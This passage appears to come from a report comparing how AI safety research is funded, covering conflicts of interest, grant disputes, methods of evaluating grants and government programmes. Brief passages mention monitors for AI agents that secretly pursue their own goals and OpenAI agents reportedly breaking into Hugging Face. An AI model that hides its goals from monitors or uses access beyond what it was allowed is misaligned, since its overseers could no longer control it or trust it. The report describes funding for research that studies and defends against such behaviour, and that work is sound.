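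A reviewer of such a project has to ask what the results would add to public information, and who could act on them first. Instead of refusing the grant, the funder could fund only part of the project or attach conditions, such as requiring the team to publish only overall scores and send the test questions privately to AI developers.

Reviewers can judge only the plan when a team applies for a grant. The team may set out to measure a known weakness and find a worse one eight months later, so a second check before publication would be useful, but it requires someone to still be in contact with the team. The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, and leaves any reporting to the organisation that pays them. It makes exceptions to its rule on open publication, but these help only if a grantee recognises the danger and asks for one.

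Having many independent funders makes this problem worse. Suppose ten funders each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the team applies to all ten, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Being able to apply elsewhere is good for most research, but it also means that one funder's refusal may not stop a project that could help someone make a weapon. This is a good reason for funders to share warnings about such projects, and for a body that pays for grants recommended by others to be able to refuse some of them.

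### Money from the companies under study

A company that pays for research on its own products can influence the field without suppressing results, by favouring topics that don't threaten its business or declining to renew a grant. Four funders handle this danger differently.

| Funder | Financial link to AI companies | What limits the companies' influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to pay for it | Philanthropic co-funders and, until 2025, an outside manager |
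| OpenAI Foundation | It owns a large stake in OpenAI | It is a nonprofit with its own grants staff |
| Astralis Foundation | It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees | The refusal itself, and a wide spread of donors |
| Coefficient Giving | It invests in some AI and biosecurity companies | By default it gives the shares to an unrelated charity |

The AI Safety Fund's backers also included Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, stood between the companies and the researchers while it ran the fund. In its last large round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals. Some of the funded work could embarrass the companies. Apollo Research, for instance, is building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

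The calls for that round covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content, subjects that concern how models behave and how people misuse them. A study of whether the companies keep their safety promises, or whether they should stop training larger models, would not have fitted well under any of them. An outside manager can protect a researcher's application from company interference but can do little to support research on subjects the calls don't cover.

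The Frontier Model Forum, which now runs the fund itself, described the selection as a "rigorous review process" but didn't name the reviewers or explain what part company staff played.

Smaller company funds can also have commercial conditions. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Small start-ups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which excludes some possible competitors. Mercor provides part of the support as time from experts on its platform.

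The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, because it becomes richer when OpenAI does. Suppose a foundation held $100 billion in a company's shares and paid for a safety study that lowered their price by 1 per cent. It would lose $1 billion, roughly what the OpenAI Foundation, as of June 2026, planned to invest across several programmes over the following year. Even if such a foundation's staff never interfered with a study, they might prefer subjects that carry no such risk.

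Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, runs the team that makes the foundation's grants on AI resilience, which covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The conflict of interest matters less for a grant to detect new diseases than for one to test OpenAI's models. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of these grants, but it had not published a list by 1 November, so outsiders can't see how much goes to research that could produce findings unfavourable to the company. One argument in the foundation's favour is that a large shareholder can press a company to act on a finding, while an outside funder can only publish it.

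Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. This suits a funder that wants to be heard in both Europe and China, but it will mean turning down more money in future. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that $40 billion a year in future giving depends on two stock market listings. Astralis would have to refuse donations from employees made rich by those listings.

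Coefficient Giving announced on 22 October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Suppose Coefficient puts $5 million into a company that makes security software for AI developers, and also funds a think tank that wants the law to require such software. If the law passes and the shares rise to $50 million, the $45 million gain goes to the malaria charity rather than to Coefficient.

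The rule removes most, though perhaps not all, of the financial motive. Coefficient is already a major donor to the Against Malaria Foundation, and a gain on the shares could reduce what it would otherwise give. Its staff may also want a company they chose to succeed. The words "by default" allow exceptions, and the rule covers only investments by Coefficient and Good Ventures, not shares that a donor owns personally. The rule still matters because the amounts are large. According to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

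Personal shares account for a large part of the conflict of interest. Tallinn could make billions from his Anthropic shares if the company goes public, according to the Estonian public broadcaster ERR's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* profile, *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. Friends say he believes that if he had not invested, someone who cared less about safety would have. He reportedly hopes to give his gains to safety charities. Shapira, a Recommender in 2026, welcomed the idea of using Anthropic's wealth to reduce the risks of AI.

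Tallinn's public priorities include speed limits on AI training and legal liability for developers, which are unlikely to increase Anthropic's profits. This is some evidence that his shares in the company don't determine his giving. Charities that rely on his funding may still hesitate to criticise Anthropic, even if he wouldn't mind.

Independent funding helps researchers most when they investigate a particular company. Redwood Research, one of the groups that examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, gets much of its funding from Coefficient. Its report would have been much harder to trust if the OpenAI Foundation had been paying its staff.

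### The dispute over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, refused some of the grants that the fund's evaluators had chosen through the S-process. SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make. According to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC can decline to facilitate a grant, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit.

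SFC sought advice on disputed cases from organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with, and nine agreed to help. SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 of the round's approximately 200 applications and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain.

SFC first told Speculators and Recommenders that the panel would vote and could approve or veto grants, although the panel's opinions were never meant to bind SFC. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, later took responsibility for the mistake, which he put down to confusion inside the company. In an update on 9 September, he said the process had led to uncertainty, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". SFC had also failed to facilitate some grants that evaluators recommended, but its account of the panel doesn't give the number.

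Some evaluators had complained in public before then. One Main Track Recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the fund had tried confusing eligibility policies, partly to avoid spending a large share of its money on advocacy. He thought this wasted evaluators' time and might exclude good projects. Another Recommender from the round replied that the fund had suggested he wait for its final policy in September before writing about the issue that concerned him most. Another commenter said that grantmakers rarely criticise their own foundation in public, and counted the post in the fund's favour.

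SFC has since said that it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. The first rule is close to the Future of Life Institute's, and most applicants could tell whether they had broken it. The second is much harder to apply, because an accurate report of a serious accident may inflame the debate, as may a campaign that accuses AI companies of risking everyone's lives.

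The choice of advisers also creates a conflict. SFC named four of the nine advisers: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The fund had recommended a grant to FAR.AI a year earlier. Tallinn, the fund's main donor, was on the Center for AI Safety's board in 2024, according to a photo caption in Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). Organisations like these know the field well, but they may compete with an applicant for money or worry that a more confrontational group will damage their reputation.

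SFC typically tells Speculators and Recommenders how many opinions were positive or negative, but only its staff and the Funders see who gave them. This lets organisations criticise each other frankly, but it also makes self-interested opinions harder to challenge. SFC could reduce this problem by asking each adviser to declare whether it competes with the applicant, and publishing how many do.

On 3 October, three days after announcing its results, the fund withdrew one recommendation. It said that after the announcement it had learned of public statements by the recipient that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The Funders would not pay the rest of the grant, but the recipient had already received a Speculation Grant.

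Donors are entitled to change their minds about a gift they haven't made, and the fund at least announced the withdrawal instead of quietly editing its list. But other grantees now know that it can withdraw a recommendation over something they say in public, and its only guidance is a broad reference to its values. Since the fund only recommends grants and other bodies pay them, a grantee who signs a lease or hires someone on the day a recommendation is announced risks not receiving the money.

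### When the donor fails

Grantees can lose money if their donor collapses, even when there is no dispute between them. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It gave quickly, partly through regrantors, and had committed about $160 million by September. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

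Suppose the fund had promised a charity $600,000 in three equal payments. It made the first two in March and September 2022, and the third was due in 2023. The charity would almost certainly never receive the third payment. It might also have to return the first two, because a bankrupt company's managers have a duty to recover money for the people it owes.

Under US law, they can try to reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which in FTX's case began in mid-August. The September payment would fall within that period. They can also challenge gifts from the previous two years, and sometimes longer under state law, if the donor was already insolvent or meant to cheat its creditors. That could include the March payment. A recipient that acted in good faith can keep money for which it gave something of value, but this is hard to show for a gift.

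If the charity had already spent $300,000 on salaries, it would have only $100,000 left to meet a possible claim for $400,000. Even before anyone filed a claim, it might have to stop hiring, pay lawyers and hold on to cash it needed for its work. FTX's new managers invited recipients to return money voluntarily and warned that passing it on to another charity would not protect them from a claim.

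Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed EA Funds, later agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Few research groups could repay a whole year's gifts from one donor. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, and some projects survived because they could turn to another large funder.

A grantee can't audit its donor, but it can ask whether the money is already in a separate charity or still depends on the donor's company, and it can wait for promised money to arrive before spending it. Neither step would help much if AI share prices fell sharply. Grantees wouldn't be asked to repay grants, but Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and newly rich AI employees might all have less to give in the same year.

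### Can a small field avoid conflicts?

Defenders of current practice argue that anyone who knows enough to judge a specialised proposal probably knows the applicant too. Funders in this field share reviewers, and staff move from one funder to another. Michael Belinsky, for example, led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme until July 2026, when he moved to the OpenAI Foundation.

Recusal can work even in a small field. Suppose each reviewer has a serious connection to one applicant in five, and that these connections are independent. A fund with one decision-maker would have nobody to judge 20 per cent of its applications. With three reviewers, that would fall to less than 1 per cent, and a panel of twelve would usually have nine or ten members free to judge. Real connections cluster around well-known people, so these figures are too optimistic for a famous institute and may be too pessimistic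 for an unknown applicant.

Disclosure is probably enough when a reviewer has only met an applicant at conferences or read her work for years, since that knowledge improves the review. It isn't enough when the reviewer's salary, shares or family are involved. In those cases, a funder can find another reviewer if the field has dozens of qualified people, and a one-person fund can pass the application to another funder.

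Several funders can limit the damage from one biased reviewer, but only if they are separate in practice. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two Funders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, are also donors to Lightcone Commons, so an applicant who has offended either of them may have fewer alternatives than the list of funders suggests. Other funders can make up for an unfair refusal, but they can't undo a grant that a biased reviewer gave to a friend's weak project.

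Funders could also recruit reviewers from nearby fields. A computer security professor with no ties to AI safety could assess an experiment on AI agents, even if she couldn't judge how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Her opinion would be most useful when everyone else on the panel knows the applicant.

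## How funders check whether their grants worked

Even a funder that chooses careful reviewers and deals with their conflicts of interest can pick the wrong project. Funders have four main ways to check whether a grant worked.

| Check | Who judges | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee's report | The grantee | How the grantee spent the money and what the work produced | The grantee often hopes for another grant |
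| Renewal decision | The funder's staff | Whether the work looks good enough to deserve more money | Staff are judging their own earlier choice |
| Outside review | Someone independent of the funder | How a whole batch of grants turned out | The reviewer knows less than the funder |
| Scored forecasts | The funder's staff, using predictions they made before the grant | How far to trust the staff's expectations | Staff choose what to predict |

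Grantees know better than anyone what they did, so asking them for a report is the easiest way to learn whether a project happened. When the next year's funding also depends on the report, as in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, grantees have a reason to make weak results sound better. The Survival and Flourishing Fund avoids this problem by generally not tracking its grantees, but it learns less from its mistakes as a result.

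A funder has to look at a grantee's work again when deciding whether to renew a grant. Joe Collman, an independent AI safety researcher, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 after it had supported him in 2019 and 2020. The fund manager Adam Gleave credited him with finding a new problem in "debate", a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue with each other (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Gleave would usually have wanted more finished research after several years of funding. He supported a further $35,000 because risky research can take a long time to produce results, but planned to give more weight to concrete output next time.

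Renewal rates are a poor measure of success. A funder that runs out of money or changes its priorities may drop a good project, and a funder may renew a disappointing one in the hope that it improves. Many small grants pay for a single project and never come up for renewal.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's published reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 to 2026, totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. For several years its managers published their reasons for individual grants. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), for example, explains a round of $875,150 for 21 grantees.

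The July 2021 report covers 18 grants worth $982,469, and some managers were frank about their doubts. Aryeh Englander, who worked on AI at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, received $100,000 to go half-time and do a PhD. The manager Evan Hubinger called the grant "quite marginal". Englander would do less work at the laboratory, and few people elsewhere would recognise his university. But the laboratory might become important in AI, and Englander had told the fund he needed a PhD to lead a safety project there.

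A later reviewer can check reasons like these by finding out whether Englander finished the PhD, stayed at the laboratory and led a safety project. Without the write-up, an outsider would probably see the degree and count the grant as a success, even if he had left the laboratory immediately afterwards.

In 2021 the fund approved $10,000 for Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, to run a competition for better measures of human happiness. Hubinger admitted that he had no strong argument for the project and was relying on Hendrycks's track record. In September 2022 the fund corrected its record with a note that Hendrycks never took the grant for this project.

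The public write-ups give an incomplete picture. By 2021 grantees could opt out of them, and the fund showed every write-up to the grantee before publishing it. These practices were considerate, but they may have kept out some awkward cases. Detailed write-ups also took a lot of the managers' time. Habryka's post on the November 2019 grants, *Long-Term Future Fund*, gave only short explanations because the managers had been too busy to write more.

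### An outside review of 23 grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, examined the results of grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, and compared what he found with the grant's aims. To keep the cost down, he worked mostly alone and contacted few people. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23.

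| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, but didn't show how he calculated it. Of the 23 grants, 48 per cent met or exceeded expectations, and these received 41 per cent of the money. If the six grants with very little information all went well too, the share of grants that succeeded would rise to 74 per cent. The largest uncertainty therefore comes from the missing information about those six grants, which were also bigger than average.

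At first Sempere took a lack of public information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. One grant of $50,000 had gone to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow, whose website was in Russian. Matyuhin told Sempere that the money had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Although his was an outside review, Sempere relied largely on Matyuhin's word when he rated the grant as successful as expected.

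The ratings compare each project with expectations, so a long shot that achieved little could still be rated "as successful as expected". The clearest pattern Sempere found was that people who had already done similar work did much better. This favours funding people with a track record, though he recognised that someone has to work unpaid first to build one.

Sempere showed his notes on individual grants to some of the fund's managers but published only two examples, because he thought public criticism could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, especially if he had made a mistake. Readers therefore can't check most of the ratings behind his published totals. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review.

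### Fewer reports and a new fund

According to Manifund, the fund's last report with written reasons for its grants covers May 2023 to March 2024. Since then, the only public records have been entries in a grants database. The managers' workload can't fully explain this, because they wrote reasons for 21 grants in April 2019 and the database lists only 20 for 2025. Earlier years had 100 to 200 grants each.

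EA Funds, which ran the fund, closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by one of the outgoing managers, explains that the managers had other work they considered more useful and that many other funders had appeared since 2017. The fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations and made grants on the side. The outgoing manager doubted that full-time grantmakers would understand the field as deeply, though he thought they were better at getting through many small applications.

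About $3.7 million was left. The managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million of it themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team.

The managers thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so they didn't pass on the old name. If they are right, donors can learn little about the new fund from Sempere's review. The review was already of limited use for judging the old fund by 2021, because the fund had changed so much. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, takes a similar view in *Effective Altruism Funds*. It evaluated the old fund in 2023 and decided to rely on that fund for its recommendations. It hasn't evaluated the new fund, so it does not yet recommend it.

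The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that give figures on its grants and response times and explain selected grants. It asked people to judge it by those reports rather than by its launch post. The first was due before the end of 2026 and had not yet appeared by 1 November.

### Forecasts that staff score later

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy recorded and checked predictions about its grants. Before recommending a grant, a programme officer could write down predictions about it, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee would open offices in two more countries by a certain date. After approval, the predictions went into a database. The officer later marked each one true or false, usually while considering whether to renew the grant.

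A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. But good calibration isn't enough. Suppose three officers each make predictions about the same eight grants, of which four succeed. Officer A gives all eight a 50 per cent chance and is perfectly calibrated, but hasn't helped anyone tell the grants apart. The Brier score also measures this:

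Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Officers B and C both sort the grants into four promising ones, three of which succeed, and four doubtful ones, one of which succeeds.

| Officer | Forecast for the promising four | Forecast for the doubtful four | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.250 |
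| B | 75 per cent | 25 per cent | 0.188 |
| C | 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.228 |

B is as well calibrated as A but scores better because she can tell the two groups apart. C can too, but loses most of the advantage by being overconfident.

By 16 March 2022 Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. Staff had marked 743 as true or false, and about half of those had come true. The average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 that staff would have got by giving every prediction a 50 per cent chance. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting, scored 0.21, though on different questions.

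The score can be split into parts to see what went wrong:

Brier score = uncertainty in the outcomes + calibration error − resolution

Resolution is the forecaster's ability to separate what will happen from what won't. For officer B, the sum is 0.25 + 0 − 0.0625, or about 0.188. Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037 for Open Philanthropy. About half of the predictions came true, so the uncertainty was almost exactly 0.25 and the calibration error must have been only about 0.004. Staff had a good sense of how unsure they should be, but they weren't very good at telling which milestones grantees would reach, possibly because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

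Staff forecasts were most clearly miscalibrated at the top of the scale, where events given a chance of more than 90 per cent happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight scored predictions were in that range, so this could be partly bad luck. An officer may also write down too high a number because her forecast is in the document she uses to persuade her superiors.

Officers scored their own predictions, so they could easily give themselves the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because staff were waiting for a renewal, and those grants may differ from the rest. Officers also partly controlled the outcome of some predictions, such as an 80 per cent chance that "we will want to renew" a grant.

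The predictions by Open Philanthropy's staff covered all of its causes, including vaccine trials and hen welfare, so the results may not hold for research on technology risks. About half were for periods of two years or less. Longer forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but this may be because staff avoided long-term questions that looked too hard.

Few funders seem to have published figures like these. GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, did a similar exercise with 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. It thought its score was reasonable but that it had a lot of work left to do.

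### Prizes for finished work

A funder can also wait until the work is finished and pay for it if it is good. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which started in 2026, divides its money between ordinary grants and prizes of this kind. It supports research on corrigibility, the tendency of an AI system to accept correction and leave people in control of it.

*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) outlined a budget of at least $200,000 for the year, about half of it for prizes. Researchers don't have to apply for a prize, and the same work can win more than once. Max Harms, who manages the fund, looks for good work himself and accepts suggestions. He paid $27,000 to six researchers in July, and the fund announced another $48,000 on 30 September. It hopes to award at least $60,000 more in December. Harms wrote in the comments on the announcement that he had set aside prize money for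 a critic of corrigibility.

*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports more than 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million in total. Eight received a total of $132,000, though Harms thought many of the others also deserved funding.

Prizes move the risk of failure from the funder to the researcher. Suppose a three-month project costs $15,000 in living expenses and has a one in four chance of producing something good. If a fund gives grants to four such projects, it pays $60,000 and can expect one success. If it offers a prize, it pays only for the success, but each researcher has to find $15,000 first and will probably not get it back. The prize would have to be $60,000 for researchers to break even on average, so the fund would save nothing.

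A smaller prize works only if people are willing to accept poor odds or would have done the research anyway. Those willing to accept poor odds include people with savings or another salary, but probably not a beginner who can't pay her rent. The prize may change little for people who would have done the research anyway, although it could encourage them to do more. Research finished before the fund existed can't have been a response to its prizes.

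An earlier contest, AI Alignment Awards, received 118 submissions on corrigibility and a related problem. Seven won between $5,000 and $16,000 and five won $1,000, so about nine in ten won nothing. Prize money averaged less than $900 per submission.

The Corrigibility Research Fund tries to reduce the problem by offering grants to start work and prizes if it turns out well. It also encourages researchers to find investors, who would pay the costs in return for a share of any prize. The investor would carry the risk, but would have to judge an unfinished project, as an ordinary grantmaker does.

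### What papers and jobs leave out

Waiting for results makes it easier to judge the quality of the work but not how much it reduced a risk. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Sempere found that Miles's nine videos in the following two years averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 before. Assuming the fund made a similar grant every year, he estimated the cost at 7 cents per view. He rated the grant more successful than expected.

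Few such grants are easier to measure than this one, but the views matter mainly if they lead some people to become researchers or donors, or change public opinion. Sempere couldn't tell how often this happened. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he might have made some of the videos without the grant.

Counting jobs has the same problem. A funder can count how many people found work in AI safety after a training grant, but not how many would have found it anyway or how much their work reduced the danger. A funder that rewards what it can count may also steer researchers towards topics that are likely to produce a paper within a year. Collman's slow work on debate would have looked bad to such a funder.

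Even a perfect measure could mislead if it covered too few grants. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to make up for the rest. If each grant has a 2 per cent chance of a major success, the chance of none in a batch of 23, the number Sempere rated, is 0.98²³, or about 63 per cent. A good fund could therefore easily look like a failure after two rounds. A bad fund could also blame bad luck, so funders that make risky grants should agree in advance what would count as a major success and how many grants to assess before judging the fund.

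### Applicants just above and below the line

All of these checks cover only grantees. Open Philanthropy recorded its predictions after approving a grant, and Li and Agha's study of NIH scores also covered only funded projects. If 60 per cent of a fund's grantees do well, the grants may have helped, or the fund may have picked people who would have done well anyway.

Comparing grantees with rejected applicants is fairer if it includes only people who scored close to the funding line, since grantees as a whole presumably had better applications. If the line is an average score of 5, applicants with 5.1 and 4.9 are probably about equally good, given how often reviewers disagree. If those just above the line do much better two years later than those just below it, the grants probably made the difference.

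The fund would have to keep its scores and contact the rejected applicants, who have little reason to reply. It should ask funded and rejected applicants the same questions, and ideally whoever rates their work shouldn't know who got the money.

Some rejected applicants will have found another funder. Harms, for instance, advised many of the people he turned down to apply through Lightcone Commons. Comparing rejected applicants with grantees therefore shows the effect of the fund's own decision, which is what its donors most need to know.

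The biggest obstacle is that there are too few applicants. Suppose a fund compares 50 people on each side of the funding line, and two years later half of the funded group and 40 per cent of the others are working on AI safety. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about ten percentage points, so the result would be almost no evidence that the grants worked. A fund would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect a gap of this size reliably. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants in total, and most of them were probably not close calls.

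Several funders could get enough cases by combining their records. Lightcone Commons already holds most of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications, shared with the applicants' consent. The new fund could also help. In *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds tells donors that the fund's team sees thousands of applications and "tracks their outcomes". If that includes rejected applicants, the fund will have outcome data that most funders lack.

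Even a large comparison would cover only borderline projects. If most of a fund's value comes from a few grants that scored far above the line, the fund could be excellent even if its borderline grants achieve nothing. The result still matters to a donor deciding whether to give the fund more money, because the extra money would mostly go to projects near the line.

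## How the money, speed and conditions compare with government programmes

Manifund lists thirteen private funders of AI safety work, which together gave about $566 million in 2025. The table gives each funder's total in millions of dollars. "Est." marks a plan, an extrapolation or an informed guess.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Typical grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
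| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 (est.) | $1.8 million on average in 2025 | Up to 3 months on open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 (est.) | Not published | Takes no applications for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 (est.) | Not published | No call open |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 (est.) | $100,000 to $15 million | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 (est.) | About $2 million (est.) | Not stated |
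| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | $549,000 on average in 2026 | 5 months after the 2026 deadline |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 (est.) | Not published | 2 months after the deadline (planned) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 (est.) | 40 (est.) | About $100,000 for grants made through Manifund | Not stated |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 (est.) | $370,000 on average in 2025 | More than 5 months after the 2026 deadlines |
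| BlueDot Impact | Under 0.1 | 11 (est.) | Up to $200,000 | 5 days to 4 weeks |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | 10 (est.) | Not published | 21 days for a first response (target) |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 (est.) | Up to $500,000 | Days at the fastest |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | 1.2 | 4 (est.) | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks |

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving's $409 million was about 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares:

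Concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

When the measure is applied to funders instead of firms, a single funder scores 1 and ten equal funders score 0.1. The 2025 figures score 0.54, slightly more concentrated than two equal funders would be. The 2026 estimates score 0.33, about the same as three equal funders, and Coefficient's share falls to 54 per cent. Much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, one of the weakest guesses in the table. Without it, Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent.

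The 72 per cent figure is fairly robust. It includes $85 million from a Coefficient fund for catastrophic risks in general, some of which may have little to do with AI. Leaving that fund out lowers the share to 67 per cent. Coefficient's public database is also incomplete. It lists $324 million for the main AI fund in 2025, but Coefficient said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field. Adding the missing $27 million, with the catastrophic risks fund still included, raises the share to 74 per cent.

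The 2026 figure for Coefficient is much less certain. The $1 billion is its budget for all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. The database showed only $287 million for the year by mid-October, although it left out a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Adding those three brings the known total to little more than half of the budget.

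The list also leaves out many funders. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025, and Astralis gave some of its first $30 million that year. Even if Astralis had given all $30 million in 2025, Coefficient's share would only have fallen to 69 per cent. Manifund's separate database of grants lists more than 800 funders, most of them presumably small. A few gifts are hard to count. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing time for British research on the safety of AI agents. By NVIDIA's own estimate, the computing time is worth $250 million over five years, and at $50 million a year that would put NVIDIA above Lightcone Commons.

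Some money appears twice in the list. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, nearly 30 per cent of Manifund's total. Coefficient's 2025 grant to BlueDot will appear again whenever BlueDot gives part of it away. These overlaps are too small to change the overall picture. It matters more that the list counts organisations instead of donors. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, gives through Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

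Grants from alumni networks and professional societies are very small compared with these sums. Mozilla's $175,000 for its former fellows is less than Coefficient gave every four hours, on average, in 2025. Only BlueDot, which began by funding people on its own courses, has grown large enough to appear in the table.

### Three government programmes

Governments have also started to pay for AI safety research through dedicated programmes. The table compares one programme each from the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada.

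| Programme | Who can apply | Award | Time to a decision | Number of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund (UK) | Universities and non-profits in any country, after checks | £50,000 to £200,000 | About 8 to 10 weeks (target) | Not stated; the budget allows 25 to 100 |
| AI Forge (US) | US universities and military academies | Up to $1.5 million over one year | Not stated | None by late August 2026 |
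| Catalyst Projects (Canada) | Social science and humanities faculty at Canadian universities | Up to C$70,000 a year for two years | 7 to 11 weeks after the deadline (planned) | Not stated |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, opened the Challenge Fund in March of that year. The budget was £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Applicants first send an eligibility statement and an expression of interest. If AISI likes the idea, one of its staff becomes the project's "Research Sponsor" and helps improve the full application before AISI makes the final decision. A programme officer at a foundation does much the same job. AISI also wants to fund work that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is the counterfactual test that private funders use.

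The fund was much slower at first. AISI's entry on the government's grants website allowed up to 12 weeks for the first stage and another 12 after the full application, with no set limit on the time for revisions in between. The fund also paid researchers only at the end of the project, once AISI had approved a final report. After three months and more than a hundred applications, AISI responded to complaints by announcing changes, including monthly payments. The later timetable on AISI's site allows two to four weeks for the first stage, about two weeks for revisions and up to four weeks for the decision.

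An earlier AISI scheme funded research on the risks AI poses to systems such as finance and health care. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science. They set it up with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of a US defence department release, puts its funding at $40 million. If all of it went to projects at the $1.5 million limit, it would fund 26.

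A university first joins the programme's forum, which had 129 member institutions by late August 2026. In each cycle it can submit one proposal of up to five pages, with a letter of support from its administration. AI Forge's Governing Council chooses some teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research, which runs the process, negotiates a contract with each winner. Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. New calls should come about every six months, and proposals for the second cycle were due on 6 November.

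AI Forge lets each university lead only one proposal, so universities have to do part of the selection themselves. Carnegie Mellon, Michigan State and Ohio State all belong to the forum, and all won grants in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Ohio State won two of those grants for different projects, but its researchers would have to agree on a single proposal to lead at AI Forge. If a university submits two, the programme evaluates only the first that meets the rules.

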